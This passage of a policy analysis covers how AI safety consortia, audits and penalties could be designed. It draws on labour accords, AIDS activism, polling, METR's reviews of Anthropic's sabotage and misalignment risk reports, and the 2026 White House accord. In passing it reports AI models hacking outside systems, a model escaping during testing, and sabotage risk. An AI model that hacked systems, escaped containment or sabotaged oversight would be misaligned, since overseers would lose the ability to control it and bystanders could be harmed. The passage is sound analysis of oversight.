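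Workers can contribute inside the factory as well as on a governing board. Laura Boudreau's *Multinational Enforcement of Labor Law* (2024) reports an experiment in which the Alliance enforced a Bangladeshi law on joint worker-manager safety committees at about half of 84 factories, chosen at random. Compliance rose and safety improved slightly, with no sign of harm to wages or productivity.

The Accord left out the factory owners, who had to carry out the repairs. They and the Bangladeshi government fought to end its operations in the country, partly through the courts. In June 2020 its inspections passed to a new local council, where brands, unions and factory owners each hold a third of the seats. Unions had held half under the Accord. But in 2021 brands and unions signed a new International Accord that kept binding arbitration, and in 2023 they extended the programme to Pakistan. The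 Alliance's members moved to a voluntary successor. The unions' legal rights against brands may have been the main reason the commitment outlasted public attention.

### How AIDS patients got into drug research

AIDS patients in the United States at first had no seats and no contract. ACT UP, a protest group founded in New York in 1987, objected that people were dying while the FDA waited for long trials to finish. In October 1988, more than a thousand protesters surrounded the agency's headquarters in Maryland, and police arrested about 180. Later that month, the FDA issued faster procedures for drugs against life-threatening diseases. Officials had already been preparing these procedures, so they were not solely a result of the protest.

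The activists also taught themselves virology and trial design until researchers took their criticisms seriously, as the sociologist Steven Epstein describes in *Impure Science* (1996). They knew that some patients, afraid of getting a placebo, had their pills analysed or shared them with other participants. Others lied about what else they were taking so that they could join a trial. If patients secretly broke the rules of a strict trial, it could produce worse data than a looser one they were willing to follow.

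In 1989 Anthony Fauci, who led the government's AIDS research, backed the activists' idea of a "parallel track", which let patients who couldn't join a trial get an experimental drug through their doctors. After a 1990 protest at the National Institutes of Health, patients and their advocates gained seats on committees of the main government-funded network of AIDS trials. A patient representative joined an FDA advisory committee in 1991, though the FDA still made the final decision. In 1992 the FDA adopted accelerated approval based on early evidence, the route many cancer drugs later took.

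A single seat for "patients" couldn't have represented everyone with AIDS, because they didn't all want the same thing. In 1994 the Treatment Action Group, which had split from ACT UP, asked the FDA not to rush the approval of saquinavir, a new AIDS drug. The group wanted a large trial to establish whether the drug helped. Other activists were furious. Most of the leading campaigners were well-educated white gay men, but the epidemic was also killing women and people who injected drugs.

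The patients had power mainly because researchers couldn't run a trial without volunteers. An accountant has no similar power over a developer whose model does accounts. Developers do need their own staff and their business customers, so those groups could probably win seats more easily than people with nothing to withhold.

### One government, several governments or observers

A single government can oversee a consortium, as the SEC oversees FINRA. It can use courts and fines, act without anyone else's agreement, and keep secrets among fewer people. But its policy may change after an election, and it has little authority abroad. Nguyen and colleagues doubted that allies would accept an American body funded by its own industry.

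Several governments can instead sit as voting members. In sport, the World Anti-Doping Agency divides its board and its funding equally between governments and the Olympic movement. This gives states real influence, but it also lets them apply pressure by withholding money. The United States withheld its 2024 contribution of about $3.6 million during a dispute over the agency's handling of Chinese swimmers' positive tests. The agency survived because no single country provides most of its funding. An AI body that depended on American money and laboratories would be more vulnerable to such pressure.

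Observers receive information but have no veto. When regulators and drug companies founded their harmonisation council in 1990, Canada took part as an observer and later became a full member. For AI, an observing government might see test methods and accident warnings while the host country kept the most dangerous results to itself. Observer seats would be easier to agree on than votes for foreign governments, but an observer that learned of a dangerous release could only protest.

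Other governments have started to ask for more than that. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), published on 21 September, had signatories from 20 countries and the European Commission. They want mandatory testing before release, with enough access for independent evaluators. They also ask UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses agreed thresholds of ability.

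A 21st country had joined by the next day, but the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India hadn't, as Stanciuc reported in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026). The leading developers are almost all American or Chinese, so the signatories have little direct authority over them but do control access to their own markets. Germany, Spain and the other EU signatories can use that control jointly through the European Commission.

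Nine governments, including Britain, France and Japan, signed a joint text with nine companies in November, according to Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Cohere signed, but Google and Meta did not. The signatories promise to follow safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, and to publish evaluation results that aren't sensitive. They also agree to explore whether a joint mechanism for cooperation would help, but don't commit to creating one, so the declaration is a pledge and not yet a consortium. They make these promises on behalf of "policy makers, researchers and developers", but no research institute, union or civil society group signed. They also promise confidential channels for employees to report dangers.

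### Whom the public trusts

Poll results on AI oversight vary with the question asked. In April 2026, Verasight's *What Do American Voters Think About AI Regulation?* (2026) asked 2,840 registered voters who should be primarily responsible for the safety of AI. Of these, 43 per cent chose companies, 28 per cent the government and 26 per cent an independent third party.

Six months later, Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked Americans to pick the three entities they most trusted to regulate AI. Independent experts from outside government and industry came first with 48 per cent, followed by a new federal agency with 33 per cent, and AI companies and an international organisation with 21 per cent each. Seventeen per cent trusted none of the options.

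Opinion may have shifted after the summer's break-ins, but the wording of the questions probably explains much of the gap. People can hold a carmaker responsible for building safe cars without wanting it to run the crash tests. Wording also affects support for a public regulator. In a Harvard-linked poll, 74 per cent of voters wanted a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI (MediaPost, *Most US Voters Want Strong AI Regulation*, 2026), more than twice the share who picked a federal agency from Navigator's list.

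AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a June survey of 1,007 likely voters, found that 62 per cent preferred government-led standards and 24 per cent preferred company-led ones. The institute is an advocacy group, so its choice of questions deserves some caution, but other pollsters have found similar distrust of companies. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a September survey of American adults, 74 per cent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 86 per cent favoured making companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development".

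Americans don't trust their government much either. In an October survey of 2,980 people, reported in *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (Agsten and Bruine de Bruin, 2026), 71 per cent had no trust in big technology companies to do what is best for society in developing data centres, and 59 per cent had no trust in the national government to do so. The survey question was narrower than AI safety.

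Survey evidence from abroad supports the doubts about an American body. Pew Research Center's *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI* (2025) asked people in 25 countries whom they trusted to regulate AI effectively. A median of 53 per cent trusted the European Union, 37 per cent the United States and 27 per cent China. The survey predates the events of 2026. Interviewers spoke to 28,333 people by phone between January and April 2025, according to Axios' *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (2025). American voters were divided on whether to coordinate AI rules with other countries. In a Fox News (2026) poll of 1,002 voters in May 2026, 51 per cent favoured coordination and 49 per cent preferred that the country act alone.

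These results favour independent experts over developers. They are weak evidence for giving workers or users a vote, because the pollsters mostly asked about experts, companies and governments. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) did report that voters of both parties thought the public should decide AI's future. But that poll was for a new group led by Alex Bores, a former congressional candidate whom the AI industry had opposed, and it offered Silicon Valley billionaires as the alternative. The same 1,502 voters ranked AI last among 13 issues they cared about.

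### What unions and campaigners have asked for

Unions have asked mainly for power in the workplace. In 2023 Hollywood writers went on strike for 148 days and won a contract under which studios can't make them use AI. Britain's Trades Union Congress published a draft law in 2024 that would make employers consult workers before using AI for important decisions about them, and give workers the right to have a person review those decisions. In October 2025 the AFL-CIO, the American union federation whose technology institute provisionally joined NIST's consortium, asked for stronger bargaining rights and also for workers to have a voice in AI research and development.

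Civil society groups have focused more on limiting the technology itself. In September 2025 more than 200 prominent people and 70 organisations called on governments to agree enforceable "red lines" for AI by the end of 2026. The 21 countries' call a year later is much weaker. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published a statement demanding a ban on developing superintelligence until there was "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific agreement that it would be safe. The buy-in condition would amount to a public veto, though the statement doesn't specify how to measure public consent.

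A consortium could meet some of these demands by giving unions and civil society groups a few seats and the right to file complaints. The Accord's unions needed that right even though they held half the votes. A union whose members use an AI agent at work could, for example, bring evidence that a developer had ignored reported failures, and an independent panel would have to hear the case.

### Whether a safety body should also handle jobs

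People who worry about AI worry about both catastrophe and jobs. In an AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten American adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers (Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026)). In Verasight's April survey, 78 per cent expected AI to increase unemployment. A consortium that told these people jobs were outside its remit might lose their support when it needed their backing for a costly delay.

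AI safety and job losses call for different tools, though. Tests before release can't predict job losses, and the remedies for those losses are mostly taxes, retraining and unemployment pay, which elected governments should decide. The International Labour Organization (ILO) also already provides a forum for bargaining over work. Each country sends two government delegates, one employer delegate and one worker delegate to its annual conference, and they vote independently.

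The Accord covered only fire, electrical and structural safety. This made its work easier to measure and let brands sign without a dispute over wages, but it left the pressure on wages and prices in place. Anner describes a "sourcing squeeze" by the same brands that were paying for safer buildings.

An AI body could do something similar and still be of some use to workers. It could make developers report which jobs their customers are automating, and pass the figures to labour ministries and unions. Workers could hold seats because they see how models fail in use. Keeping pay and redundancies off the agenda would also protect the safety rules, because developers couldn't offer a retraining fund in exchange for a weaker test.

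## Enforcement by detection, penalties and the power to stop a release

A consortium can have the right members and a fair board and still fail, because a developer may do better by breaking its rules than by keeping them. The economist Gary Becker set out the condition for preventing this in *Crime and Punishment* (1968). A rule deters a firm that cares only about money if

chance of detection × penalty > gain from breaking the rule.

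The probability of detection has to include the chance that somebody acts on the discovery. If an auditor catches half of all breaches and a regulator punishes half of those, the relevant probability is one in four.

### What a fine of 3 per cent would deter

Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Suppose a developer with annual revenue of $50 billion skips a month of required safety work to release a model sooner, and the Commission has a one-in-five chance of finding out and imposing the maximum fine.

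The largest possible fine is $1.5 billion, so the expected fine is $300 million. The developer takes in $4.2 billion a month, so this is roughly two days' revenue. Even if the Commission were certain to find out, the fine would equal only eleven days' revenue.

A month's revenue overstates the gain, though, because the developer would have kept selling its older models during the safety work, and many customers would have waited for the new one. Serving extra customers also uses expensive computing power. If the new model raised sales by a fifth and computing used half of the extra revenue, a month's head start would be worth about $417 million. Cheating would still be profitable, but raising the chance of detection from 20 to 28 per cent would be enough to stop it.

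The fine would deter less if customers won in that month stayed for years, or if the Commission imposed far less than the maximum. But a developer caught cheating may also lose customers and staff, which adds to the penalty. The fine is the weakest deterrent for a newcomer that has no sales and lives on investors' money. Its maximum fine is €15 million, so its expected fine is €3 million.

A regulator that measures penalties in time doesn't need to estimate the gain from cheating. Suppose a developer that skips a one-month review has to take the model off the market if it is caught. If every month of sales is worth the same, a one-in-five chance of detection makes cheating unprofitable once the suspension lasts more than five months. This holds whatever a month of sales is worth, so the same rule works for a start-up and for Google. But AI models lose their value quickly, so the suspension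 would probably have to cover the model's successor too.

### What an auditor needs to see

The chance of detection depends largely on external audit, in which an outside party checks whether a firm keeps its stated safety rules. Suppose one in every 10,000 records of an AI agent's work shows a breach. An auditor who reads 2,000 records at random has about an 18 per cent chance of finding a breach, close to the one in five above. She would need to check about 23,000 records for a 90 per cent chance, so she would have to search them by computer. If the developer picks the records, her chance may be zero.

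The auditor also needs to test the models staff use inside the company, including versions customers never get, with and without their safeguards. Records of past alarms would show her how staff responded. She should be able to interview employees in private, since they know which written rules people ignore. She would learn much less by checking only that a management system exists, as Responsible Care's auditors did.

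METR's reviews of Anthropic are among the most detailed public examples of outside scrutiny of a developer. In March 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6 (METR, 2026). Anthropic provided an unredacted copy and other private material. METR (2026) also used its own tests, including its estimate of the model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. With tests like these, an auditor does not have to rely entirely on evidence that the developer selects.

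Anthropic had also argued in a February report that Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report didn't adequately support this. METR was criticizing the argument and did not conclude that the risk was high. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public report and wrote an updated review to cover the changes. Criticism can evidently lead a developer to improve a document, at least when the developer invited the critic.

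Anthropic's next risk report, in August, was 186 pages long. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, the report covered three dangers: misaligned models in high-stakes settings, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. METR reviewed the misalignment section in October. Its best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do catastrophic harm and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

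Anthropic had left some examples out of the public version, and these led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

In November METR estimated from internal data that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research, and judged that Anthropic's August report had understated the acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. That reason is respectable, but the redactions prevent outsiders from checking the estimate.

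METR handled secrecy better in its spring assessment of four developers. As in its Hugging Face report, it told readers whether the redactions hid anything important. Every auditor should do the same. If important evidence has to stay secret, a second auditor or a government official could read it and say publicly whether it supports the conclusion.

These reviews mostly assess whether a developer's argument about risk is sound. A compliance audit would check whether staff followed the rules on a particular day, and would need more routine access than METR has had. METR also had no power to act on its findings beyond publishing what Anthropic allowed.

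### A limit that rests on predicting text

Access doesn't help much if the auditor has nothing reliable to measure. On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A developer could pass each limit only after showing that its safeguards were adequate. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, to set the limits.

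Give a model a passage of N words, and let p₁, p₂ and so on be the probabilities it assigned to the words that actually came next. Then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N).

If a model gives three successive words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the product is 1/64 and the perplexity is 4. This means its predictions are as uncertain, on average, as a choice among four equally likely words. A better predictor has a lower perplexity, so a limit on ability would set a minimum permitted perplexity.

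An auditor might choose perplexity because it takes little compute, needs no human graders, and doesn't run out of hard questions as exams do. The auditor could also measure it on unpublished text, which no developer could have trained on.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also thought the measure would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for good results.

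That last objection is the most serious. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at long tasks without making it better at predicting text. Two models could both have a perplexity of 4 even if one could only continue an essay and the other could break into a company's network. A developer that had reached the limit would spend its money on this kind of training instead. It could also keep the kind of writing that auditors test on out of its training data.

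Kaplan is probably right about perplexity on its own. A limit that combined perplexity with tests of hacking or research ability would be harder to evade, but the developers would have to agree on those tests as well. Each developer would gain from measures that left out its own strengths, so an outside body should choose the measures.

The disagreement makes enforcement harder because if nobody can tell whether a model has crossed the limit, the chance of detection is close to zero, and no penalty is large enough to make up for that. Anthropic's safety policy already has a threshold for AI-accelerated progress. On 10 November the company said it had met the threshold, judging by its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not by what it had observed from current ones. Another developer could have looked at the same evidence and denied meeting the threshold, and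 an auditor would have struggled to prove it wrong.

### From advice to exclusion

Even an obvious breach doesn't always deserve the heaviest penalty. In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres, a law professor, and John Braithwaite, a criminologist, proposed that regulators start with advice and persuasion, then escalate in steps to a warning letter, a civil fine, prosecution, suspension of the firm's licence, and finally revocation, which excludes the firm from the industry. A regulator moves up a step if the firm resists and back down if it cooperates.

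Ayres and Braithwaite expected most cases to end at the lowest step, advice. Many firms want to comply, and they share less information with a regulator that treats them as criminals. But advice works partly because both sides know that tougher steps can follow. The middle steps matter too, because a regulator that can only close a firm will hardly ever act. It would not, for example, ban a model with millions of users over a late report.

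The ladder works only if there is time for a second offence. If a developer publishes the weights of a model that can help make a biological weapon, a warning letter is useless. Penalties for releasing a model without a compulsory weapons test, or for hiding a serious incident, should therefore start near the top of the ladder.

An AI version might look like this:

| Step | Who could lawfully take it | Main weakness |
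|---|---|---|
| Private advice | Any auditor, consortium or agency | The developer can ignore it |
| Publishing the finding | A regulator with legal authority, or a consortium whose members agreed beforehand | Firms may share less next time |
| A fine | The European Commission; California's attorney general for breaches of state law | May be less than the gain |
| Costlier insurance, or none | Each insurer acting alone | Rich developers can cover their own losses |
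| Loss of government contracts | Public agencies, under purchasing rules | The government may need the model |
| Loss of computing supply or market access | Each supplier acting alone; governments under export or product law | Also hurts customers who did nothing wrong |
| A halt to release | The Commission within the EU; in the United States, no agency with general authority | The model may go on running inside the company |

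Publication is an easy penalty to impose, and it suits a developer that has ignored an auditor's finding or missed a deadline. Using it against a firm that has just voluntarily reported a harmless near miss would be a mistake. Auditors usually sign confidentiality agreements, so a consortium would need each member to consent to publication when joining.

Fines are harder for a private body to impose. FINRA can fine brokers because its authority is backed by statute. A consortium with only a contract would have to base any fine on a reasonable estimate of the harm to other members, because American courts won't enforce a contractual sum meant to punish. The Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that deceives the public about its safety practices, but it usually can't impose a fine for a first offence. In *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*, Gold (2026) reported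 a September proposal to have the agency enforce disclosure rules for certain AI companies.

Insurance works as a penalty in nuclear power because the regulator requires cover and the industry's insurer reads INPO's reports. AI developers face no such general requirement. Insurers may have more influence over smaller developers and the businesses that use their models. They have a standard for safety audits to check against, which the AI Underwriting Company released in 2025 with input from AI companies and more than 250 executives at large firms (Deutscher, 2026, *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*). Each insurer can refuse to cover a careless developer, but a joint refusal could be an illegal boycott.

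Government contracts are a more practical means of enforcement in the short run, because agencies can write safety conditions into them without a new law. Federal rules also let agencies bar a contractor, generally for no more than three years, to protect the government but not as a punishment. This might have little effect on a company that sells mostly to consumers.

Cutting off computing power or a market would hurt nearly any developer. The US government came close to doing this with its export controls on Anthropic's models in June 2026. Those controls exist to protect national security, so they are poorly suited to a violation such as an audit that is six months late. The European Commission can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model in the EU, which suits such a violation better.

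Unlike the other steps, a halt to release prevents the gain instead of taking it away later. Developers sometimes halt their own releases. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that OpenAI stopped the rollout of a new model on 28 September over safety concerns. It is uncertain whether OpenAI would do so again if a rival were about to take its customers. A halt also needs to cover internal use when the danger is that a model will escape during testing, as in the Hugging Face attack.

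Exclusion from a voluntary consortium, unlike expulsion from FINRA, would do little unless one of these other penalties came with it.

### The White House accord

The main American attempt at common rules, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, has so far stayed at the lowest level of enforcement. President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed it on 29 September 2026. Dario Amodei signed for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Jensen Huang for Nvidia and Elon Musk for xAI, now part of SpaceX.

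Zuckerberg had the idea the week before, while sitting next to House Speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner for China's president. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) first reported this, and Politico confirmed it with five people who knew about the meeting. Zuckerberg circulated a draft, and Huang helped win support for it. The text that was ready when the president wanted one therefore came from a company it would cover and an executive who had spoken against new regulation.

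According to Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the lunch where the others agreed to the accord, but neither company signed it. Both companies belong to the Frontier Model Forum and sell computing power to other developers. The accord therefore places no obligation on two of the industry's most important suppliers.

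*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the signatories' four commitments. The accord had no timetable until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force and agreed on the dates listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

| Commitment in September | Date agreed in December |
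|---|---|
| Internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment, and keep it from hacking other systems | Roadmap by 31 December 2026; minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027 |
| An internal team to check that the controls work and that staff fix problems | 31 December 2026 |
| An independent external auditor or evaluator | Hired by 31 December 2026; no date for finishing the work |
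| An independent committee of the board, which receives the auditors' reports | The companies "will aim" to hold a meeting by 31 January 2027 |

The companies also promised to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. If they do, the accord will begin to look like a safety consortium. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force that oversees the accord. One of its vice chairs is Andrew Ferguson, who heads the Federal Trade Commission.

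The structure is sensible in principle. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) described a New York Times report, published on the day of the signing, that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. An internal team can't do much about executives who dismiss its warnings, but a board committee that hears directly from the team and an outside auditor might be able to do more.

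But each company hires its own auditor, and none of the four commitments requires publishing the auditor's findings. The accord also doesn't specify what auditors may see, although METR's experience suggests that access largely determines what they find. Several signatories already had some of these controls before the accord.

The accord, which Trump called "morally binding", sets no penalty for breaking it. Under Becker's formula, the expected penalty would therefore be zero however good the auditors are, but existing law raises it a little. A company that publicly claimed to follow the accord while ignoring it could face a deception case from Ferguson's agency, and investors could sue a listed company that misled them. OpenAI and Anthropic have both prepared to sell shares to the public, though Altman said OpenAI would delay its sale until it could make safety decisions with confidence.

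Shri Narayanan of the University of Southern California thought the accord aimed to balance regulation with room for innovation, including better safety methods. His colleague Robin Jia doubted that anyone should trust self-policing so much after the summer's hacking incidents.

### The bill that one senator blocked

On the same day, Congress had a chance to add a legal threat. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, asked the Senate to pass the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026, but Ted Cruz, a Republican, objected (Roll Call, *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House*, 2026; Belmore, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*, 2026).

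The bill would have created an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department to set enforceable technical standards and security controls. Developers would have had to adopt safety plans and give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release. They would have had 30 days to report an incident, or 72 hours if it posed an imminent threat to national security.

Warner had asked for unanimous consent, which a single senator can block, so the result doesn't show how a majority would have voted. Cruz said the bill gave the board and the Commerce Department too much authority, and that he would prefer a role for "independent judges". He also wanted any federal standard to deal with the growing number of state AI laws. He was working with another Republican and a Democrat on his own bill about catastrophic risks. Josh Hawley, also a Republican, cited national security that day in calling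 for compulsory testing before release.

Two weeks earlier, a stronger law had looked possible. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a draft from Senate negotiators that would have combined that power with a duty of care for AI companies and overridden state AI laws. By the morning of the accord, the bipartisan talks had stalled, and it was unclear whether senators could even introduce a bill before the election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). In Segerson and Miceli's terms, the companies signed when the chance of a law was probably falling, which may help explain why they could agree to such a mild accord.

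Brian Schatz, who sponsored the bill with Warner, questioned whether companies preparing enormous stock market listings would restrain themselves if it hurt their share price. A listing could also encourage caution, since a serious accident would lower the price, but investors would notice a delayed product within the quarter and an accident might not happen for years.

### How companies kept their 2023 promises

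Between July 2023 and July 2024, 16 companies made voluntary commitments to the Biden administration, such as testing models before release, sharing information about risks, protecting model weights from theft and labelling AI-generated content. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the eight commitments into a detailed rubric and scored each company on what it had publicly disclosed.

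OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, but the average score was only just over half. Companies did worst on protecting their model weights, averaging 17 per cent. Eleven of the 16 scored zero on that commitment, so the other five must have averaged a little over half.

The method probably makes some companies look worse than they were. A developer that guarded its weights well but said nothing, partly to avoid helping thieves, would still score zero. The scores also can't show whether the pledges changed anything, because nobody knows what the companies would have done without them. Even so, a promise that outsiders can't check is of little use to a customer, or to a rival deciding whether to keep its own promise. The 2026 accord improves on the 2023 pledges by requiring an outside auditor, but it will have much the same problem if the audits stay private.

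### Starting with voluntary rules

The best case for voluntary rules begins with speed. The accord went from a dinner conversation to six signatures in about a week, while senators who had been negotiating for longer couldn't agree on a bill. Zuckerberg told reporters it was "a start" and something the whole industry could accept. Amodei, who wanted much more, also called it a start.

Voluntary rules are also easier to correct than laws. A consortium could drop a perplexity limit at its next meeting, while Congress might have spent years trying to repeal one it had passed in November. Auditors would learn which records they need while the rules were still voluntary. Companies that had already paid for audits would have less reason to oppose a law that made their competitors pay too.

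Ayres and Braithwaite would let an industry regulate itself first. If that failed, the government would move to "enforced self-regulation", in which each firm writes its own rules, the government approves them, and breaking them becomes an offence. Detailed government rules would come only after that. California's fines for developers that break their own published frameworks already provide part of the second stage.

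This argument requires that any failure of the voluntary stage be visible and that a harsher measure be ready to follow. The accord meets neither condition yet. Its text states that it may "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", but gives no date or test for doing so. David Sacks, the president's adviser, treated the signing as if the companies had already accepted their responsibility.

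The task force could fix the visibility problem without a new law by asking each signatory to publish its auditor's name, the questions the auditor examined, any access the company refused, and a statement about redactions. The other enforcement powers would have to come from Congress, which could pass a short law that makes the four commitments compulsory on a fixed date and lets a regulator suspend a release if the developer has no completed audit. Microsoft and Amazon would then have to comply as well.
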